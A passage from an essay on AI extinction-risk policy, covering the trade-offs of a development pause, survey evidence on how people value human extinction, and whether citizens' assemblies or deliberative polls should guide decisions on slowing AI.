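Even a three-month pause could help if safety research is fast enough. Suppose the leader's system carries a 20% risk and the rival's would carry 30%. If research halves the remaining risk each year, the pause lowers the leader's risk to about 17%, and it reduces the overall danger if the chance of being overtaken is below about one in four. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the pause reduces the overall danger only if that chance is below about one in twenty.

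Rivals may also tolerate more risk than humanity should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. He warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. A company that would refuse to launch at a 30% risk might launch if better techniques lowered the risk to 10%.

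Governments can impose a slowdown on every company in their own country, which removes the domestic rivals but not the foreign ones. Bostrom lists several ways this could go wrong:

- Developers move to less cooperative countries or work in secret.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI into military programmes, with less public oversight.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous when it ends.
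- A temporary ban becomes permanent, and people never get the benefits.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some depend heavily on how the government designs the policy. For instance, a law that covered military programmes would avoid the second. A successful campaign for a pause could also have good side effects, and he acknowledges that even a failed one might increase funding for safety research.

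An agreement between the United States and China would address Trump's objection most directly, because neither country would have to fall behind. Bostrom describes a limited version in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle. He considers a strict worldwide ban riskier because it could become permanent and the system for enforcing it could become oppressive.

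Supporters of a slowdown can accept that stopping alone might backfire and still want their government to seek an agreement with rival countries to slow down together. Opponents can reply that the other side would cheat. Who is right depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden training run before it gave the cheater a decisive lead. If they could, each country would have less reason to race out of fear of the other, and a slowdown could lower the total risk. Otherwise, a country that kept the agreement might fall behind one that broke it.

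## Whether the public's answers should guide the decision

A government has to know what people think extinction would destroy before it can follow public opinion on extinction from AI. Most people say extinction would be bad, but when asked plainly, few consider the death of everyone much worse than the death of nearly everyone.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater loss between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the second loss was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent everything that might have followed.

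Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned this into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers randomly gave each of 1,251 British and 855 American participants one of five versions. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater.

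| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% |

The majority answer to the plain question isn't a mistake. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only the people alive today should choose the first. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that sympathy for the victims distracts people from the loss of the species. The evidence from the sterility version is weaker, since its effect in the US sample could be due to chance.

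The reminder was only that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing all of them. Participants could have worked that out themselves, yet the reminder roughly doubled the share who thought the last step was worse. Many people seem to leave the long-term future out of their answers even though they care about it once someone mentions it. Some may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

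The version with a very good future changes the facts as well as the emphasis, so a person could answer it differently without being inconsistent. It describes a future without war, crime or sadness, which the survivors of a catastrophe that kills 80% of people would eventually enjoy. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future considered extinction worse than others did.

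The table leaves out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. If they are included, the British shares are 19% for the plain question, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future, so leaving them out doesn't explain the increases.

Schubert and colleagues repeated two of the versions with other groups. Among Oxford students, 37% thought the last step was worse when asked plainly, and 77% did when asked to imagine a very good future. Among 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, the shares were 86% and 95%. Many people who campaign on extinction therefore start from a moral judgement that most of the public doesn't make unprompted.

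The same team ran all of these replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) shares one author with that team but didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. It found that between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and a Chinese one thought extinction within about a century would be bad, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. When Americans rated a list of reasons, they gave some of their strongest endorsements to the loss of human progress and the duty to protect future generations. As with the threat from AI, people more readily recognise the long-term loss when it is on a list than mention it unprompted.

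### How weakly people respond to the size of a harm

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer. Their median answer for all of humanity was 9.5%.

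That is still very high. A 9.5% chance of killing 8 billion people means 760 million expected deaths, as many as would die if 760 cities of one million people were destroyed. Hardly anyone would put a threat to 760 cities behind homelessness or transport, so people can't have reached this threshold by counting lives. Psychologists call this weak response to the size of a harm scope insensitivity.

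The lower threshold also had no detectable effect on priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue, such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), people who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the others averaged 0.54. This difference could be due to chance.

Teaching people to calculate expected value made little difference to their priorities either. In a second experiment, participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training. The training did lower their estimates of extinction risk, from a median of 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that participants didn't know how to apply the lesson to extinction.

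Yet the average priority differed between the two experiments. People without the training averaged −0.68, which puts current issues ahead of extinction, whereas both groups in the January experiment put extinction slightly ahead on average. Both experiments used the same scale and the same five current issues. But the January participants had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, while the others had estimated how likely extinction was, and this difference may have affected their answers.

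### Reasons to follow public opinion

An AI that caused extinction would kill people who never agreed to the risk and, unlike a patient offered a dangerous operation, had no way to refuse it. A public decision is the nearest substitute for everyone's consent. Without one, a few developers and officials choose the risk for everyone. People who would lose from a delay, such as someone waiting for a cancer drug, should have a say for the same reason.

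A slowdown would also have to survive elections. Coleman and colleagues warn that when the public and experts disagree, people may not accept the policies experts recommend, which leads to conflict and makes the policies less effective. A government that slowed AI against the wishes of most voters might lose office, and its successor could reverse the policy. This is a good reason to respect settled opinion, but few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so many may not have a settled view.

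Officials already rely on ordinary people's judgements when they weigh costs and benefits. The $10 million at which they usually value a statistical life comes mostly from workers' choices about pay and risk, and most workers aren't experts on mortality. An official who uses that figure but ignores every poll has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

One possible explanation is that the workers gave up actual pay, while poll respondents give up nothing. Another is that cost-benefit analysis adds up how much each person gains or loses, whereas a poll only counts how many people are on each side. Suppose 80 people would each pay $100 for a slowdown that costs 20 others $1,000 each. The slowdown would have 80% support, but the losses would exceed the gains by $12,000.

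### Reasons for caution about public opinion

Wording and response format can change the public's estimates far more than any new evidence about AI is likely to. The same college graduates estimated the risk at both 2% and 1 in 30 million, and a government can't base a policy on both numbers.

Many respondents also know little about the subject. In a survey for the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 53% of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. This is a good reason to doubt their forecasts, but a poor reason to dismiss their objections to bearing a risk, since voters also decide on wars and taxes without being experts. AI experts also disagree too much for the public simply to defer to them.

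People not yet born have no vote, and neither do today's children, who have more years to lose than adults do. A majority of adults could accept a danger that falls mostly on others, or refuse growth that would mostly benefit later generations. Schubert and colleagues' reminder suggests that an ordinary poll may also understate how much adults care about the long-term future. Someone who gives future people great weight could argue that no present majority has the right to risk their existence. But future people haven't chosen the economists or officials who would speak for them either, and anyone speaking for them would still have to decide how much future lives count.

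### Values from the public, probabilities from forecasters

One compromise is to let the public decide what matters and leave forecasts to specialists. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had agreed beforehand, and an assembly could later judge whether they had acted legitimately. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate worked in a similar way when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies and considered who should bear the burdens.

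In an economic model of AI risk, the public would say how much to value survival and how much weight to give future generations. Forecasters would estimate the danger and how much a slowdown would reduce it.

But the two kinds of question are hard to separate. How bad people think extinction would be depends partly on how good they expect the future to be, which is a forecast. Forecasters also disagree, so someone has to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and that choice could decide the policy.

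People's stated values can also contradict each other. In 2022, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve that priority, and 71% gave a probability higher than their own estimate of the risk. At least a third must therefore have agreed that reducing the risk should be the top priority while giving estimates that implied extinction wasn't likely enough to justify it.

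When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. An official who wanted to defer to the public's values would have to choose between the ranking and the 63%. The ranking is probably the better guide, because people had to compare preventing extinction with other goals, and because some people agree with any statement.

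The 2022 sample also gave one of the few answers about how much to spend. Their median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk from all causes, compared with the 2% they thought it was spending. The recommended spending in the main case of Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP for AI risk alone. But nobody asked the respondents which taxes they would pay or which services they would cut.

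### What people say after deliberation

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Ideally a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, lasts longer, and ends with recommendations. In either format, organisers could tell people how much slowing AI would reduce growth before asking whether they would accept that.

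No assembly or deliberative poll appears to have published before-and-after figures on AI extinction or on the price of a slowdown. The deliberations held so far were mostly about AI systems that people already use:

- For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, the organisers polled 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they discussed chatbots. Some opinions changed substantially, and people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved towards each other, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024).
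- The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum whose participants received a list of costs and benefits. In several countries they saw considerably more benefit in AI afterwards.
- In a forum on AI agents, participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it, the Freeman Spogli Institute reports.
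- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 Americans in October 2025, with a control group of 273. They discussed algorithms that make decisions about housing, healthcare and work, not advanced AI.

The closest evidence comes from the Harvard book event, where a self-selected audience gave higher estimates of the risk after hearing one speaker's case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that newcomers and people who already knew the arguments began with similar estimates, but newcomers ended with higher ones. Newcomers may have had time in an hour to take in the argument but not to weigh the replies to it.

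People became more worried at Harvard, while participants in several countries became more positive in the generative AI forum. The topics and questions differed, so the contrast doesn't show which format informs people better. But it suggests that the results depend on what participants hear, so whoever writes the briefing for a deliberation on slowing AI could strongly influence its outcome.

Switzerland has held an assembly that touched on loss of control. The EPFL AI Center invited 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 40 volunteers from those who replied met for four days in November 2025. They said AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but that result can't show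 whether the discussion made anyone more or less worried.

Researchers have also tested what people think after reading both sides of an argument without discussing it. For *Artificial Intelligence: A National Survey of Registered Voters*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) surveyed 3,610 registered American voters from opt-in panels in February 2024. The voters first read a briefing, which said that AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy and that some experts feared highly autonomous systems could become uncontrollable, while others thought these fears were exaggerated. They then read arguments for and against each policy. Experts on both sides had checked the text.

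About three-quarters wanted the United States to work towards an international agency with intrusive powers over large-scale AI projects. A separate proposal would have the government test AI that makes important decisions about people. Majorities found four of the five arguments against it convincing, but 81% still supported it. For each of those four arguments, at least three in ten people must have found it convincing and still supported the tests. People can evidently support AI rules despite strong objections, but it is easier to accept an argument that rules hamper innovation than a $2,000 loss of income.

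Other proposals are more ambitious. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies that month. An assembly that sets the pace of AI would have to deal with probabilities as well as values, which goes beyond the role Xiyue recommends.

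### A majority that has never heard the price

Suppose 70% of a country's adults want AI to slow down, but nobody has told them what that would cost. The government is considering a one-year delay to the most powerful systems. By the rough figures used earlier, the delay would cost each person about $1,700 a year and be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points.

If the government follows the majority, it will introduce the delay. But the 70% didn't choose that policy, and some of them might change their minds if they heard about the $1,700.

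An official who ignores the poll would rely on forecasts and the value of a statistical life. By that standard, the delay must reduce extinction risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is almost a quarter of the total risk if the total is 3%, but more than the total if it is 0.38%. An official who accepted the lower figure would therefore reject the delay, overruling 70% of the public because of a forecast that nobody can check.

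Under the compromise on values, researchers would ask people how much a cut of 0.7 points is worth to them, and forecasters would judge whether a delay could achieve it. If forecasters expect the full reduction, the delay is worthwhile at an average answer of $3,000 a year but not at $500, even if the forecasters are right. The researchers would have to describe the same reduction that the policy is meant to achieve. The amount people would pay depends only weakly on the size of a harm, so multiplying their answer for a cut of 0.07 points by ten could greatly overstate what they would pay for 0.7.

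A deliberative poll could present a few hundred randomly chosen people with the whole choice, including the $1,700, the rival forecasts and the possibility that other countries won't slow down. If support fell from 70% to 30%, the original majority would be a poor reason to introduce the delay, but if it fell only to 60%, the government could say with some confidence that informed citizens accept the price.

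The government could also act only on findings that stay the same when the question is reworded. Most Americans prefer caution to speed in many differently worded polls, so that preference qualifies, but no single estimate of extinction risk does. However, none of these polls gave people a price, so their agreement doesn't show whether people would still prefer caution if they were given one. The majority is good evidence of support for safety measures that cost households little, such as independent tests before a system's release, but weak evidence of support for a delay that costs each person $1,700 a year. The government could introduce the tests now and hold a deliberative poll on the delay.
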